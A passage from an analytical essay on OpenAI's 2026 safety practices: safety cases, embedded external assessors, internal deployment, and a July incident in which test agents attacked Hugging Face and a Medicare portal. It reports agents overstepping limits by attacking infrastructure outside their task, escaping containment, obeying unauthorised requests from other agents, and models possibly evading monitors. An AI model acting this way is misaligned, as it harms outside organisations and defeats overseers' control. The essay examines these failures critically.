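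The proposal also has weaknesses. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and some of them lead the research that a veto would delay. The guidelines make senior leaders answerable for safety in their performance reviews, which could encourage care but could also discourage them from reporting problems. A safety case covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that the complexity added by each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation. Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully.

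The proposal brings OpenAI closer to the older approach of arguing that a system is safe before operating it. It also partly answers Miles Brundage's fear that OpenAI would demand overwhelming evidence of danger before it slowed down, because the developer would have to make the case for going ahead. The developer would still rely on experience, since much of the evidence would come from earlier training runs and their failures.

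In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. On 18 November it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment.

### What the outside assessors can see

In November, OpenAI named four groups as embedded assessors, which will begin with models in training and internal use. Mowshowitz describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of its people will spend four months within OpenAI examining whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because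 it is unfavourable.

In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's Slack and only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the relationships.

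Giving assessors access to staff could matter a great deal. In May, one team at OpenAI knew something that the people who dealt with the July outage did not. An assessor might have connected that knowledge to the outage by reading both groups' messages, but probably not from the test results alone.

### How "deployment" came to include internal use

OpenAI's arguments for iterative deployment in 2022 and 2023 were about products that customers or the public used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment more broadly, as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which would include a company's own employees using it to write code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its obligations under US and European law, also covers internal deployment in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight.

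The account of the long-running model went further by citing, as an example of iterative deployment, a model that no outsider could use. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reported that the company had begun to protect models earlier in training and in more of its own tests, as well as before release. Three months later, OpenAI gave internal deployment its own set of controls.

The wider meaning makes sense because an agent that can read a company's messages and change its code can do harm long before the company sells it. Internal deployment also allows the same cycle of limited use, monitoring and correction, with fewer people exposed to the faults.

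Internal use provides only the first of the three benefits OpenAI claimed for iterative deployment, learning about safety. Society cannot adapt to a model it does not know about, and people outside the company get no early benefit from it. But if a developer can learn what it needs from its own staff, the argument for releasing a model publicly in order to learn is weaker. Nate Soares had made a similar point to Altman in 2023.

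OpenAI can answer that its staff don't represent the general public. Use by a few thousand technical employees would probably not have revealed how ChatGPT affects teenagers in distress, or what spammers would do with GPT-3. Internal use seems better suited to showing how agents behave with powerful tools, because staff give agents these tools early and can inspect their work.

Even the wider meaning does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. OpenAI learned about that failure from an accident in its research.

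### Whether the warnings worked

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and on a hopeful reading the events of 2026 went roughly as iterative deployment requires, with failures appearing while people could still survive them. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and it acted even though doing so somewhat hindered its research. It has also applied some of the lessons to later models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, both of which had happened in July.

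On a more critical reading, OpenAI was lucky that others were watching. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and OpenAI did not learn about the Medicare portal for weeks. The organisations harmed had not agreed to take part in any test. Public release played no direct part in these discoveries, so they do little to support the claim that OpenAI needs to release models to make them safe.

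The hopeful reading fits OpenAI's response after July better than its conduct before. More than six weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the attack, during which the company restarted its tests without understanding what it had seen. In September, it detected an escape within minutes and stopped work the same month. OpenAI had learned, but from a failure it had already had the chance to prevent.

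The harm in July was limited partly because the agents were trying to get answers to a test. They had enough access to do much worse. Agents with the same skills and a more destructive aim might have deleted Hugging Face's data or used its servers to attack the people who download models from it. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence that the next such failure will also be mild.

Public release did contribute indirectly, because experience with products had led OpenAI to develop protections for its customers. Its later experiment suggests that these protections would have prevented most of the attempts to compromise infrastructure, but OpenAI had left them out of the tests where its models were most dangerous.

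One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It could be the last if later models become better at avoiding attention, and the monitoring gap that METR and Redwood reported in October shows that models have already had an opportunity to do so. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI says much the same and now relies on monitoring and alignment as well as sandboxes.

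Future warnings will also be useful only if companies keep acting on them despite the competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of why common rules are needed, because it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
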